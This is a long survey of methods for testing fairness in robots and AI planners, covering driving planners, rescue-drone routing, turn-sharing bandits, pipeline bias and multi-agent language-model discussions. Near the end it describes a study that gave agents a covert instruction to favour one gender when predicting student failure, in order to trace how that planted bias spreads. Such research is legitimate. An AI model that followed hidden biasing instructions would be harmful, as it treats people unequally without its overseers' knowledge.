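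A high score on this test isn't obviously desirable in a robot. In all four countries, people on balance favoured those with higher status, so a robot that copied them would serve the celebrity first. Age is also a protected characteristic in many places, and a majority's preference for the young doesn't justify neglecting an old man in distress. As Ng and Kasneci acknowledge, preferences about fatal crashes may not carry over to tutoring or rebooking a ticket. They intend the survey scores to describe each country, not to set a moral standard.

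The audit is more useful for exposing rigid rules. GPT-4o's choices between many and few were usually the same in every country, which disadvantages the single wheelchair user in the hotel scenario. Its choices about status depended on the scenario. In the rehabilitation scenario, it always chose the homeless patient in 9 of the 16 combinations of country and prompt. When a celebrity and an ordinary traveller both needed a new ticket, it always chose the celebrity in 14 of the 16. The same model's yielding decisions hardly changed with the pedestrian's identity, so a good result on one task doesn't justify skipping tests on the others.

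Changing the prompt helped only sometimes, and telling the model to reason step by step could make the match worse. Adding examples of local attitudes improved the match most reliably, but those examples described the same tendencies the test was measuring, so they in effect gave the model a hint.

The larger, younger or higher-status side was always option A, which is a weakness because some models may favour whichever option comes first. To check for this, the researchers subtracted the same small amount from every rate and found that the ranking of countries barely moved. But this subtraction can hardly change a ranking, and it would not detect a preference for option A that was stronger in Japanese than in English. Swapping the options in half the runs would be an easy way to detect such a difference.

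### Would a real robot do this?

The most common objection to these experiments is that the prompts include facts a robot wouldn't have. A car approaching a crosswalk can't detect that the pedestrian is Jewish or has ADHD, so results for those traits are probably of little relevance to driving. But visible traits can enter a prompt by accident. When Qwen-3-VL described the street scenes for FairYield, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender without being asked to in 258 scenes, about 8% of the total (203 with men and 55 with women). The input to any planner that used those captions would have included that information. Filtering out such details is a possible remedy, but the filter has to catch all of them.

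A robot at home has many more ways to learn about people's personal traits. Its owner may mention a diagnosis or a religious holiday, and the robot may store that for later. Some developers also deliberately give robots information about personal traits, for instance to adjust how close a robot stands to people from different cultures. An auditor can deal with the objection by listing which traits could reach the planner being tested, and by which route, before choosing the descriptions to test. For a delivery robot, the list might contain only age, apparent gender, skin tone and mobility aids, while for a care robot it could include nearly every trait in the 2025 study.

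Another objection is that the models tested are small or out of date, which is a strong objection to the 2025 study. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), which announced the findings that November, called such robots "currently unsafe for general purpose real-world use" based on tests of much older models. The researchers may be right about current models, but those tests can't show it.

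The models' age and size don't fully explain the results, though. Qwen-3 is newer than Llama-3.1 or Mistral 7B, yet it had by far the largest gaps in the yielding test. Small models are also worth testing because a car can't always wait for an answer from a distant data centre and may need a model that runs on board. A maker who replies that a larger model would do better should have to show that the vehicle will use it.

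Some evidence covers newer models, but it doesn't come from robots. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on 1,505 photographs of faces. The models included the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model. The questions concerned hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. Some resembled decisions a security robot would have to make, such as whether the person is likely to be a threat, and the correct answer to most of these was "cannot tell".

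GPT-5.2 treated the groups almost identically, with an average gap of 0.2 points in how often they got an unfavourable answer. Yet only 77% of its answers were sound, meaning that they followed the facts in the question or stated that a face wasn't enough to go on. Llama-3.2-Vision did far worse, giving a definite answer 99% of the time to questions about people's roles or status that no photograph could settle. It did this for every group, with a difference of only 0.7 points between them, so a comparison of groups alone would miss the problem.

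Small gaps can also be overstated. Khazaie and colleagues point out that InternVL3's answers to healthcare questions were unfavourable 0.9% of the time for Black people's faces and 0.1% of the time for Asian people's, a gap of less than one percentage point but a ratio of nine to one. But with 171 Asian faces and six relevant questions, 0.1% is about one answer. Two or three more would have brought the ratio down to three or less, and the study reports no margins of error. A robot that screens thousands of visitors a day would soon make enough decisions to show whether such a ratio is real.

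The main objection for vehicles is that answering a question about a scene isn't driving. A car keeps reassessing the crossing as it approaches, and other modules, such as the layer that checks the path in Waymo's design, may brake regardless of the language model's output. Such a layer could turn a decision not to yield into a late, hard stop, so that the pedestrian is frightened and waits longer but isn't injured. Repeated decisions, like repeated camera frames, help less than they seem to, because the language models in the yielding test always gave their most probable answer, and a planner that works this way will repeat a wrong answer for as long as its input stays the same.

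Text tests, like tests of detectors on single images, are best used to choose which cases to stage with the complete vehicle. A planner that passes the text tests still needs the staged tests, because captions and camera images may affect it in ways that typed descriptions don't.

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly, so there may be no intermediate decision to inspect, such as a list of scored options. *RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) includes one such model, π0, in a test of 2,127 simulated grasping tasks. Its "visual bias" concerns attributes of objects and scenes, such as an object's colour and the camera's angle and distance. The term does not cover the treatment of people, so a low success rate with grey objects is an engineering problem and not discrimination.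 π0 succeeded in 54% of the tasks that varied the colour and 30% of those that varied the camera's position.

The benchmark is in effect a paired test for visual features, and its method could still be adapted. A tester could have the robot hand the same cup to people who differ in skin tone, age or wheelchair use. The test should use several camera positions, because changing the viewpoint made the effect of colour considerably stronger in these experiments. There would be no scores to read, so the tester would have to measure physical results, such as how close the robot's hand came, how fast it moved and whether the person got the cup.

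## Testing how a machine moves and shares out its help

A robot can detect two people equally well and still treat them unequally. It may pass twice as close to one person as to the other, or reach one an hour sooner. Detection tests can't reveal this because they end once the robot has found somebody. Testers also have to record the robot's route, its speed and distance near people, how long it keeps them waiting, and the order in which it serves them.

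The quality of physical help can also differ between people. *Robots, safety, and bias*, the research group Civic and Responsible AI's list of its own publications, summarises a 2025 study of a simulated assistive robot that learned by trial and error. The robot performed differently depending on the person's waist size, partly because it had practised unequally with different bodies. Better training could fix that, but the task itself can also be harder with some bodies.

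### A rescue drone over Oxford

Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, imagine a drone that searches the English city of Oxford for victims of a disaster such as an earthquake. It starts from a base in the city centre and must return there before its battery runs out. Its planner uses census data to send it where many people live. The goal is to find as many people as possible on each trip, whatever their age or ethnicity.

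Most residents of the crowded centre are students in their twenties, mainly white English, and older people tend to live further out. When the team simulated a thorough search around the base, the drone's chance of finding a person depended strongly on that person's age and ethnicity. The people on the route were far younger than the city's population as a whole and could arguably have survived longer without help. The ethnic pattern was less simple, because neighbourhoods with larger minority populations lie outside the centre, but Chinese residents and white residents from other backgrounds are overrepresented within it.

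The age gap is indirect discrimination unless the goal has a sufficient justification, and finding more people is a serious justification. Brandão and colleagues still consider the gap unfair by the standards of disaster response, which give priority to the people most at risk.

The simulation covers one trip, but a real drone would make several. If later trips reached the suburbs, older people would be harmed by having to wait longer. Census data also record where people live, and they may be elsewhere at midday. A tester should therefore simulate the whole rescue at more than one time of day and compare how long each group waits.

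### What a fairer route costs

The original goal is to choose the route ζ that maximises

N(ζ) = number of people found, with length(ζ) ≤ the drone's range

Brandão and colleagues set out several alternatives. To compare them, suppose a city has 8,000 younger and 2,000 older people, and four routes are within the drone's range.

| Route | Younger people found | Older people found | Total | Chance of being found (younger, older) |
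|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 760 | 40 | 800 | 9.5%, 2% |
| Mixed | 480 | 120 | 600 | 6%, 6% |
| Outskirts | 250 | 200 | 450 | 3.1%, 10% |
| Half-and-half | 110 | 110 | 220 | 1.4%, 5.5% |

The centre route finds the most people. Only the mixed route achieves demographic parity, but it reduces the drone's coverage by 25%, or 200 of the 800 people. The mixed route is also best under a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which maximises the worst-off group's chance of being found.

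A planner can also guarantee every group a minimum chance of being found, then find as many people as possible. A minimum of 2% would allow the centre route, while 3% would rule it out and make the mixed route best. Another option is to give extra weight to people in greater need. If the planner counts each older person as more than about 3.2 younger ones, the outskirts route is best. It can also aim for a fixed ratio, such as equal numbers of older and younger people, which leads to the half-and-half route.

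A small difference in the formula can change which route the planner chooses. The 2020 paper describes the Rawlsian rule as maximising the least-likely group's probability of being found, but its formula uses each group's share of the people found. With that formula, the planner would choose the half-and-half route in the table because that route's smallest share is 50%, even though it finds fewer people from both groups than the mixed route. An auditor should check the formula in the planner's code as well as the description in the manual.

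In *Fair navigation planning*, a shorter paper with the same main title, Brandão (2020) had the planner try to match the ages of the people it found to the ages of everyone in Oxford. The planner found fewer people on fairer routes, because older residents are more scattered and live further from the base. The trade-off formed a curve on which each point was a different route, so a rescue service would have to decide how many people it was prepared to miss for a given gain in fairness.

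No route on the curve achieved exact parity. One reason is that a small part of a city rarely has the same mix of ages as the whole. Another is that the search used an evolutionary algorithm, which could not examine every possible route and may have missed some good ones. Fairness could therefore require giving up less than the curve suggests.

Brandão also compared parity between men and women with a strict 50–50 target. The strict target could lead to a route that found fewer men and fewer women. Reporting only the gap between the sexes would make this look like an improvement, so testers should also publish the number of people found in each group.

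Standard route-finding methods handle parity poorly because they add up a fixed value for each step, but a block's effect on parity depends on whom the drone has already found. Suppose a fifth of the city is older, and a block contains 10 older and 10 younger people. If the drone has found 10 older and 90 younger people so far, visiting the block raises the older share from 10% to 17%, closer to the 20% target. If it has found 40 older and 60 younger people, the same block raises the share from 40% to 42%, further from the target. In the Oxford example, replacing parity with an approximation that adds up step by step doubled the unfairness. The tester should therefore calculate the gap from the finished route rather than rely on the figure the planner minimised.

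### Deliveries, taxis and noise

The same problem can affect any machine that has more places to visit than it has time for. Civic and Responsible AI lists a 2021 study of robots that have to cover a whole area. Methods that aimed to minimise average waiting time favoured some social groups, because the groups lived in different places. The study's alternative kept unfairness low throughout the search, not just at the end. It also ran 200 times faster than evolutionary algorithms, which would help a planner that has to recalculate when a road closes.

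Noise from delivery drones can burden people who never order anything. In a 2023 simulation using real population data, Zhou and Brandão found that noise rose rapidly as a fleet grew. Noise hotspots extended far beyond warehouses and charging stations, and were loud enough to annoy people and interfere with their activities. Zhou and Brandão's routing algorithm spread the noise more evenly across the city, but an equal share may not be fair if one neighbourhood orders most of the parcels, or if another already has a motorway.

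For driverless taxis, Brandão and colleagues suggest guaranteeing fair waiting times in every part of a city, much like a minimum service on public transport. Prices also need checking, because if a company charges more for routes with a higher risk of theft or vandalism, people who already live with the crime also have to pay for it.

An audit of taxis or delivery robots can compare either places or people, and the results may differ. Two districts that each get 100 deliveries a day appear equal, but if one has 1,000 residents and the other 4,000, the smaller district gets four times as many deliveries per person. Comparing places is still useful where nobody has reliable data about residents, and it raises fewer privacy concerns. A sensible approach is for the auditor to send identical orders to addresses across the whole service area and record refusals, prices and waiting times. The auditor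 can then match the results to census data, although these describe the neighbourhood and not the person who ordered.

### How a robot learns to leave some people less room

Many robots use recordings of people to learn how to move through crowds. Londoño and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers a scoring rule that would explain the recorded behaviour. The robot then plans its movements with that rule. If the people in the recordings tended to pass closer to some pedestrians than to others, the rule will penalise the robot less for crowding those pedestrians, and the robot will pass closer to them too.

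A robot that learns from people how much distance to leave can copy their bias even if group labels are removed from its data. Suppose people leave 90 cm for members of group A and 60 cm for members of group B. The groups are equally large, and 80% of each group can be correctly identified by walking style, while the rest walk like the other group. If the robot leaves the average distance that people left for each walking style, it leaves 84 cm for those who walk like group A and 66 cm for those who walk like group B. On average, members of A then get about 80 cm and members of B about 70 cm, so the robot has copied roughly a third of the human bias.

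A model can also go wrong because it has too few examples. If it is trained mostly on people on foot, it may plan around wheelchair users as though they could step sideways. More recordings of wheelchair users could fix this, but more recordings of the same biased walkers would only reinforce their bias. Correcting the policy requires knowing the cause, so a tester can first measure the distances in the training recordings. If they already show a gap between groups, the robot has probably copied it; otherwise, the detector or the learned model is a more likely cause.

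### Measuring clearance, detours and delay

According to *From Learning to Relearning* (2021), researchers had yet to study fairness measures for robots that navigate among people, and a single measure would be impractical because the situations vary so much. Three simple ones cover much of what a pedestrian would notice:

Clearance = smallest distance between the robot and the person, including any chair, cane or guide dog

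Detour = distance the person travels with the robot present − distance without it

Delay = time the person takes with the robot present − time without it

The starting point of a clearance measurement matters because keeping the same distance from everyone's centre gives wheelchair users less room. If a robot keeps its side 80 cm from the centre of each person it passes, it leaves 55 cm for a person 50 cm wide and 45 cm for someone in a wheelchair 70 cm wide.

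Measuring detours can reveal harms that measuring clearance misses. When a robot stops in a narrow gap, a person on foot may step off the curb and walk an extra metre, while a wheelchair user has to go back 15 metres to the last curb cut. To measure delay, testers should time each volunteer over the same stretch with and without the robot, so that they don't mistake a volunteer's slow pace for a delay caused by the robot.

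Averages can hide the worst encounters. The average delay is 6 seconds whether ten people each lose 6 seconds or nine lose nothing and one is stuck in the road for a minute. The audit should also report the delay in the slowest tenth of encounters and how often the robot comes closer than a fixed safe distance.

These tests can need fewer people than detection tests do. If clearance has a standard deviation of 25 cm and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10 cm gap, the number needed in each group is

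n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² ≈ 98

That means 98 different people, not ten volunteers who each pass the robot ten times.

Some differences in how a robot treats groups of people are justified. According to *From Learning to Relearning*, it is usually acceptable for a robot to move at different speeds around younger and older people, because of their physical differences, but not to do so because of race. Responding to each person's actual pace would be better still, and would also help a thirty-year-old with a sprained ankle. To check whether pace explains a difference in treatment, the tester can compare how the robot treats younger and older volunteers who walk at the same pace. If it still treats them differently, pace is not the explanation.

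### A minimum share for every teammate

Robots that work with a team have to divide their help, for instance when one robot brings parts to two factory workers. Serving the faster worker may increase output but could leave the slower one idle.

Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The robot doesn't know how skilled each person is, so it has to learn from results while it works. A common method, called upper confidence bound (UCB), gives the next turn to the person with the highest value of

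average result so far + 2 × √(ln T / n)

where T is the total number of turns and n is the number that person has had. Results are on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term is larger for people who have had few turns, so the robot keeps trying them until it has enough evidence. Over a long task, though, the weaker person will hardly get any more turns.

Claure and colleagues add a guaranteed minimum share, v. Their strict version divides the task into blocks of 1/v turns and reserves one turn in each block for every person. UCB assigns the remaining turns. With two people and a minimum of 25%, each block has four turns. One person always gets the first and the other gets the third, and UCB assigns the second and fourth.

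Suppose the robot makes 60 deliveries, and the faster worker assembles ten units per delivery and the slower one six. If the robot already has data showing who is faster, it gives that worker every free turn.

| Guaranteed share | Deliveries to the faster worker | Deliveries to the slower worker | Units assembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 600 |
| 25% | 45 | 15 | 540 |
| 33% | 40 | 20 | 520 |
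| 50% | 30 | 30 | 480 |

In this example, a 25% guarantee reduces output by a tenth, and equal shares reduce it by a fifth. The 2019 paper proves that the algorithm's losses stay small compared with a robot that keeps the same guarantee and knows from the start who is best. The proof therefore doesn't cover the output lost to the guarantee itself.

A random version gives each person at least a 25% chance of each turn. The guaranteed share is the same on average as under the strict schedule above, but a weaker person who gets only the minimum has a 10% chance of getting nothing in a run of eight turns (0.75⁸). Under the strict schedule, nobody waits more than three turns. For a care robot, that difference could matter more than the average share.

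The guarantee applies to individuals, so the robot doesn't need data on anyone's race, sex or disability. But there can still be a gap between groups. If disabled workers are slower at one task and all get 25% while their colleagues get 75%, the robot meets the guarantee, but there is still a disparity for the auditor to examine.

### What the Tetris players thought

To see how people respond to these shares, Claure and colleagues recruited pairs online to play Tetris together. An algorithm, which the players knew as a robot, decided who controlled the falling pieces in each of 30 turns. The guaranteed share was 25%, 33% or 50%. The final analysis included 282 people.

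Among players who scored lower than their partners, trust in the system was higher with a 33% guarantee than with 25% (p = 0.037). It was also higher with equal turns than with 25%, but not quite significantly (p = 0.061). The evidence is rather weak. The paper gives a p-value of 0.025 for the overall comparison of the three conditions, but the test statistic reported with it corresponds to about 0.045. Answers to two questions about fairness did not differ significantly between the conditions.

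The conditions also differed less than you would expect from their names. With a 33% guarantee, the weaker players got nearly as many turns as their partners. The UCB formula helps explain this. In a game of only 30 turns, its second term is 1.17 for a player who has had 10 turns and 0.82 for one who has had 20, so the stronger player's average would have to be about 0.34 higher, a third of the whole scale, to keep a two-to-one lead in turns.

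With the 25% guarantee, weaker players rated their own share as less fair (3.97 on a seven-point scale) than stronger players rated theirs (4.82). Some players understood the logic but still disliked the result. One felt that the more competent player had more turns, "Which makes sense but was why it felt unfair."

More equal turns didn't significantly reduce the teams' scores, and the median score was higher. The researchers suggest that weaker players may have tried less hard when they had fewer turns. If so, the factory example is too simple in assuming that a worker's output per delivery stays constant, and a robot that neglects slower workers could make them even slower.

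An online game differs greatly from a factory, so testers should repeat such studies with the robot in the room. They should also ask for people's views more than once. Many studies before *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) asked about fairness only at the end, but in that paper, unequal support from a robot reduced trust whether it came early or late.

### Robots that enforce rules

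A security robot gives people things they don't want, such as orders to leave. People tend to resist instructions from robots. In SKEMA's interview *Pr. Valentina Pitardi* (2025), the marketing researcher says this is largely because people feel it is less fair to be told what to do by a robot.

Ye and Robert's *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) examines two kinds of fairness in robots with authority. Distributive fairness concerns who gets which outcome, and interactional fairness concerns how the robot treats people in the process. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026) reports the main finding, that clear explanations and consistent enforcement increase trust in these robots.

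People can, however, trust a robot that treats them inconsistently. Imagine that a robot sees 100 people from each of two groups cycling where they shouldn't, and stops 60 from one group and 30 from the other. Each person stopped gets a polite and accurate explanation, but none of them can see that the robot stops one group twice as often, so a survey might still show high trust.

A paired test would have volunteers from different groups break the same rule in the same place. The tester would record whether the robot stops them, what it tells them, how long it keeps them and whether it calls a guard. Some volunteers should follow the rules, so that the test also reveals wrongful stops. For example, a robot enforcing a "no vehicles" rule might wrongly stop a woman in a powered wheelchair, even if it explains the rule clearly and applies it to every wheelchair user.

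### Equal shares, greatest need or greatest total benefit

Judging how a robot shares out its help requires deciding what a good division would be. The argument for maximizing total benefit is that it counts everyone the same. If the drone takes the mixed route, it finds 200 fewer people than it could have, and those people have a complaint too. But maximizing total benefit tends to put people who are hard to reach or slow to serve last every time.

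Equal shares make sense when people have equal claims, or when the robot can't tell whose claim is stronger. They are also fairly easy to check. Brandão and colleagues add that parity could help to keep a rescue agency neutral, since critics often accuse disaster missions of favouring particular groups. One way to balance equality against the total is to maximise

u₁ + u₂ − α|u₁ − u₂|

where u₁ and u₂ are the benefits to two people and α sets the penalty for inequality. If a care robot can give two residents either 10 and 4 hours of help or 6 hours each, the equal division wins when α is above 1/3. The formula doesn't reveal what α should be, but it forces somebody to choose a number and defend it.

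The argument for putting need first is that the same help does more for someone who has little. Planners can represent this by adding up the square roots of people's benefits. Another hour of help then adds √2 − √1 ≈ 0.41 to the total if it goes to a resident who already gets one hour, but only √10 − √9 ≈ 0.16 if it goes to one who already gets nine. But the robot has to know who is in need, and it may misjudge that from people's identity, as the language models did when they assigned rescue priorities.

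Helping the people most in need conflicts less with maximising total benefit if planners count lives saved instead of people found. Suppose that 5% of the younger people and 20% of the older people on the drone's routes would die unless it found them. The centre route would then save 46 lives, the mixed route 48 and the outskirts route about 52, so the outskirts route would save the most lives despite finding far fewer people. If the risk to older people were 15%, the centre route would be best again, with 44 lives saved against about 42 for each of the others. Nobody is likely to know the risks that precisely after an earthquake, so a rescue service should check whether its chosen route would still be best if its risk estimates were wrong by a reasonable amount.

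A robot can also follow different principles for different characteristics. For a hospital robot, Brandão and colleagues suggest visiting urgent patients a set number of times as often as less urgent ones, while giving men and women the same attention. The tester should compare men and women within each level of urgency. If more of the urgent patients are men, men will get more visits overall. The tester should not count that against the robot, provided that staff assess urgency fairly.

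## Tracing bias between modules and between cooperating agents

In a self-driving car, modules such as the detector and planner pass their output down a chain, and pedestrians encounter the combined result. If the first module performs worse for some groups of people than for others, that gap can grow, shrink or vanish by the time the car brakes. Cooperating agents pass on faults in much the same way, but they can also respond to each other.

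### Two modest gaps make a large one

Suppose a car's detector finds 95% of the people in group A who are waiting to cross and 85% of those in group B. The planner yields to 98% of the detected people in group A and 90% of those in group B, and the car never yields to anyone it hasn't detected. Then

yield rate = share detected × share of detected people the car yields to

Multiplying the detector's rate by the planner's gives 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% for group A and 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% for group B. The combined gap is 16.6 percentage points, compared with 10 for the detector alone and 8 for the planner alone.

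The ratios between the groups multiply too. Group B's rate is 0.89 of group A's in the detector, 0.92 in the planner and 0.82 in the whole car. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proves that the ratios multiply in two-stage decisions where only those who pass the first stage reach the second. This creates another problem for the common rule that a ratio above 0.8 is fair. Three modules with a ratio of 0.9 each would all pass, but the machine built from them would have a ratio of 0.73 and fail.

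Engineers can use the same arithmetic to decide which module to fix first. In this case they should start with the detector, because raising group B's detection rate to 95% would cut the overall gap to 7.6 points, while raising its yield rate in the planner to 98% would leave a gap of 9.8 points.

These sums are correct only if each rate is measured on the right people. For the detector, those are people about to cross, because they need the car to stop. Imagine that a detector finds 97.5% of wheelchair users on the sidewalk but only 85% of those about to cross, perhaps because parked cars hide them. If four in five wheelchair users in the test images are on the sidewalk, the overall rate is 95%, and an audit of all the images may not reveal the lower rate for those about to cross.

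The planner's rate, in turn, has to be measured on people the detector found. These people are probably easier to see than those it missed, so a planner tested on hand-labelled scenes may behave differently in the car. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study this dependence on who is left after the first stage. They show that even two stages can produce arbitrarily large unfairness, which naive auditing can't uncover when it is systematic.

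A real car may also brake for something it can't identify. If it stopped for 60% of the people its detector missed, the yield rates would rise to 96.1% and 85.5%, and the gap would shrink to 10.6 points. A tester who multiplies the modules' rates without counting this backup will underestimate how often the car yields and overestimate the gap.

Timing also complicates tracing, because a detection can come too late to be useful. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a simulated car running the Apollo driving software hit a deer that it never detected. It would not have hit a pedestrian of regular height in the same place. The researchers attributed the crash to both perception and planning. In another simulated crash, Apollo detected a pedestrian only at close range, so it braked too late.

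According to Apollo's documentation, the planner takes account of a pedestrian whom the car detects more than 15 metres away. With a cut-off like that, a difference of a few metres in detection distance can completely change the response. For example, a detector might first find an adult at 17 metres but a small child only at 11 metres, below the cut-off. The deer example is a good reason to record the distance at first detection as well as whether detection happened, though it is not evidence about groups of people.

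### When one bias hides another

Now suppose the planner yields to 98% of the detected people in group B but only 88% of those in group A, while the detector still finds 85% of group B and 95% of group A. The whole car then yields to 83.6% of group A and 83.3% of group B, so testing only the whole car would show almost no gap.

If an engineer then improved the detector for group B, a gap of 9.5 points would open up between the groups. That would look like a step backward, although group B would be safer and group A no worse off. Removing the planner's special treatment of group B instead would be dangerous, because the car would then yield to only 74.8% of that group. Testing the planner alone could not have shown that this special treatment was making up for the detector's misses.

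A later module can compensate only up to a limit. Even a perfect planner can't raise group B's yield rate above 85%, because the other 15% never reach the planner. Bower and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a company that interviews only one or two minority applicants can't hire more than that. In their worked example, minority applicants are three times as likely as others to get an interview but then a third as likely to get the job, so the expected hires are the same as if every applicant had an equal chance at each stage.

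Modules can also produce a gap when neither has a fault at all. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, analyse tasks that compete for the same person, such as a job advert and a grocery advert with one space between them. A station robot could have the same difficulty if it has time to do only one thing for each passenger. Say it offers to carry luggage for 60% of older passengers and 20% of younger ones, which matches their needs, and separately picks half of each group to show the way. If luggage always comes first, the shares who get directions are

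older: (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 20%

younger: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40%

Both modules treat people fairly, yet older passengers get directions half as often as younger ones. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for some pairs of fair modules, no rule for breaking ties between the tasks avoids this. Their remedy is to choose the task at random first, then decide whether the person should get it. With a coin toss, 25% of each group would get directions. But this would be hard to defend to a passenger with a heavy suitcase, because the share of passengers who get any help would fall from 80% to 55% among older people and from 60% to 35% among younger ones.

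Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of separate components can't safely establish whether a system is fair. Testing only the whole system isn't enough either, because biases that cancel each other out may stop doing so after a software update. A tester needs both kinds of test, plus a run in which the planner receives a hand-checked list of everyone present. Any gap between groups that remains in that run comes from the planner or a later component.

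### Agents that read each other's answers

Most research on bias between agents uses language models that exchange text. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave groups of four agents multiple-choice questions from three collections of stereotype tests. The correct answer was always some version of "unknown", and the other two options relied on a stereotype. Each agent first answered alone. It then read the others' answers and reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds.

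Some agents had instructions to represent the social groups in the question, which the researchers call conflicting identities. Others represented unrelated groups or none. The agents also had instructions to cooperate, debate or compete. Three measures follow the stereotypes from round to round:

Emergence rate = share of conversations in which a stereotyped answer first appears in this round

Propagation rate = share of agents open to an earlier stereotyped answer who switch to one in this round

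Amplification rate = stereotyped answers in this round / stereotyped answers at the start

If one agent in four starts with a stereotyped answer and two of the other three adopt it in the next round, the propagation rate is 67% and the amplification rate is 3. In the worst cases, emergence reached about 70%, propagation exceeded 80% and amplification exceeded 3. Emergence and propagation both peaked in the first round of discussion, so a tester who reads only the final messages will miss the round where most of the bias arises and spreads.

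Amplification is a ratio, so it can be high when few answers were stereotyped at the start. This helps explain why a GPT model had its highest amplification when its agents cooperated or debated, even though those conversations ended with fewer stereotypes than competitive ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also report the share of conversations in which no agent gives a stereotyped final answer. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini on BBQ, one of the three collections.

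| Agents' identities | One agent alone | Four cooperating | Four debating | Four competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.776 | 0.267 |
| Unrelated to the question | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.880 | 0.718 |
| None | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.928 | 0.865 |

The comparison with a single agent puts a group of four at a disadvantage, because one stereotyped answer from any of them is enough to spoil a conversation. If each agent had a 0.864 chance of a clean answer and answered independently, only 0.864⁴ = 0.557 of conversations would be clean. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the true figure for four agents that never talk probably lies between 0.557 and 0.864. The cooperative result of 0.843 is near the top of that range, so talking may even have helped. The competitive result of 0.267 is far below the range, so the harm is hard to attribute to the number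 of agents alone.

Few robot makers would tell their agents to compete on behalf of rival ethnic groups, so the bottom row of the table is closer to most real systems. An exception might be personal assistants that bid for the same taxi, each with detailed information about its owner. The result also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B and conflicting identities, the clean share was 0.499 for a single agent, 0.406 when agents cooperated and 0.177 when they competed.

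### Whether more communication makes it worse

In a further test with five cooperating agents, Nguyen and colleagues varied which agents could read each other's answers. With GPT-4o-mini, 81.8% of conversations were clean when every agent could read all the others' answers, and 86.9% were clean when the agents were linked in a chain, which has 40% as many links. The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-70B, which rose from 70.7% to 83.9% in the chain. The number of agents stayed the same, so this comparison avoids the problem of extra agents adding chances to fail.

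However, bias can grow along a chain of agents. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) had four agents in a row divide probability among three people who differed in age, gender and race, for example as candidates for a benefit. Each agent saw the reasoning of all the earlier ones. On average, the split became more uneven with each agent, and using other layouts and job roles did not stop the trend.

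The study measures unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an equal split and 1 when one person gets everything. By its formula, a move from 60/20/20 to 70/20/10 raises the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.6. But the coefficient could also rise because one person has the better claim and the agents become more certain of it. The study reports preferences for younger people, women and Black people, which certainty alone wouldn't explain, but a paired test that swapped the descriptions would give stronger evidence that the chain amplifies bias and not just confidence.

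In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran such a test on 120 real emergency-department cases. They changed only the patient's race and had five agents discuss how urgently to treat each case. They repeated this with five models and four layouts, from a chain to a group in which every agent could read all the others. In all 20 combinations of model and layout, the team gave the Black version of the patient more urgent treatment on average, as the agents had done when working alone.

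No layout was reliably better. The gap was largest in the chain for two models, in the fully connected group for a third, in the ring for a fourth, and in the hub for a fifth. The gaps were also small, at most 0.069 of a level on a five-level scale, which is equivalent to moving about seven patients in 100 up one level. These results are good evidence against a general rule that fewer links between agents mean less bias, at least when every agent already shares the bias.

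The study also shows why such bias is hard to trace. Removing every demographic word before the final decision did not change the gap, because it was already present in the agents' ordinary clinical numbers. A robot's messages could also carry bias without naming a group. For example, "slow object, confidence 0.6" could refer to a wheelchair user without mentioning the wheelchair. Other messages, such as scene descriptions, may mention a pedestrian's gender when nobody asked for it. Each message may look reasonable on its own, so Wang and colleagues use a paired test of the whole team, running the entire system once for each version of the same person and comparing the final decisions.

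### Planting a bias and following it

Natural bias is hard to follow because nobody knows where it started. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted one, much as a plumber puts dye in a pipe. Their agents predicted which students would fail a course. The researchers gave some agents a covert instruction to favour female students, or male ones, in borderline cases. They then measured the effect by Favor Bias Strength (FBS):

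FBS = fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate + rise in the other group's

Suppose that, without the instruction, the system predicts failure for 30% of women and 34% of men. If planting a bias toward women changes those figures to 20% and 38%, FBS is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. A score of 0 means that the instruction had no effect, but the system may still be unfair, because any gap that existed before the instruction is part of the baseline.

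The largest system had three language-model agents. One explained patterns in the data, one made predictions, and the third, a judge, settled disagreements between those predictions and those of a conventional statistical model. These are the results on mathematics students when the planted bias favoured women.

| Model | Explainer only | Predictor only | Judge only | Sum of the three | All three together |
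|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

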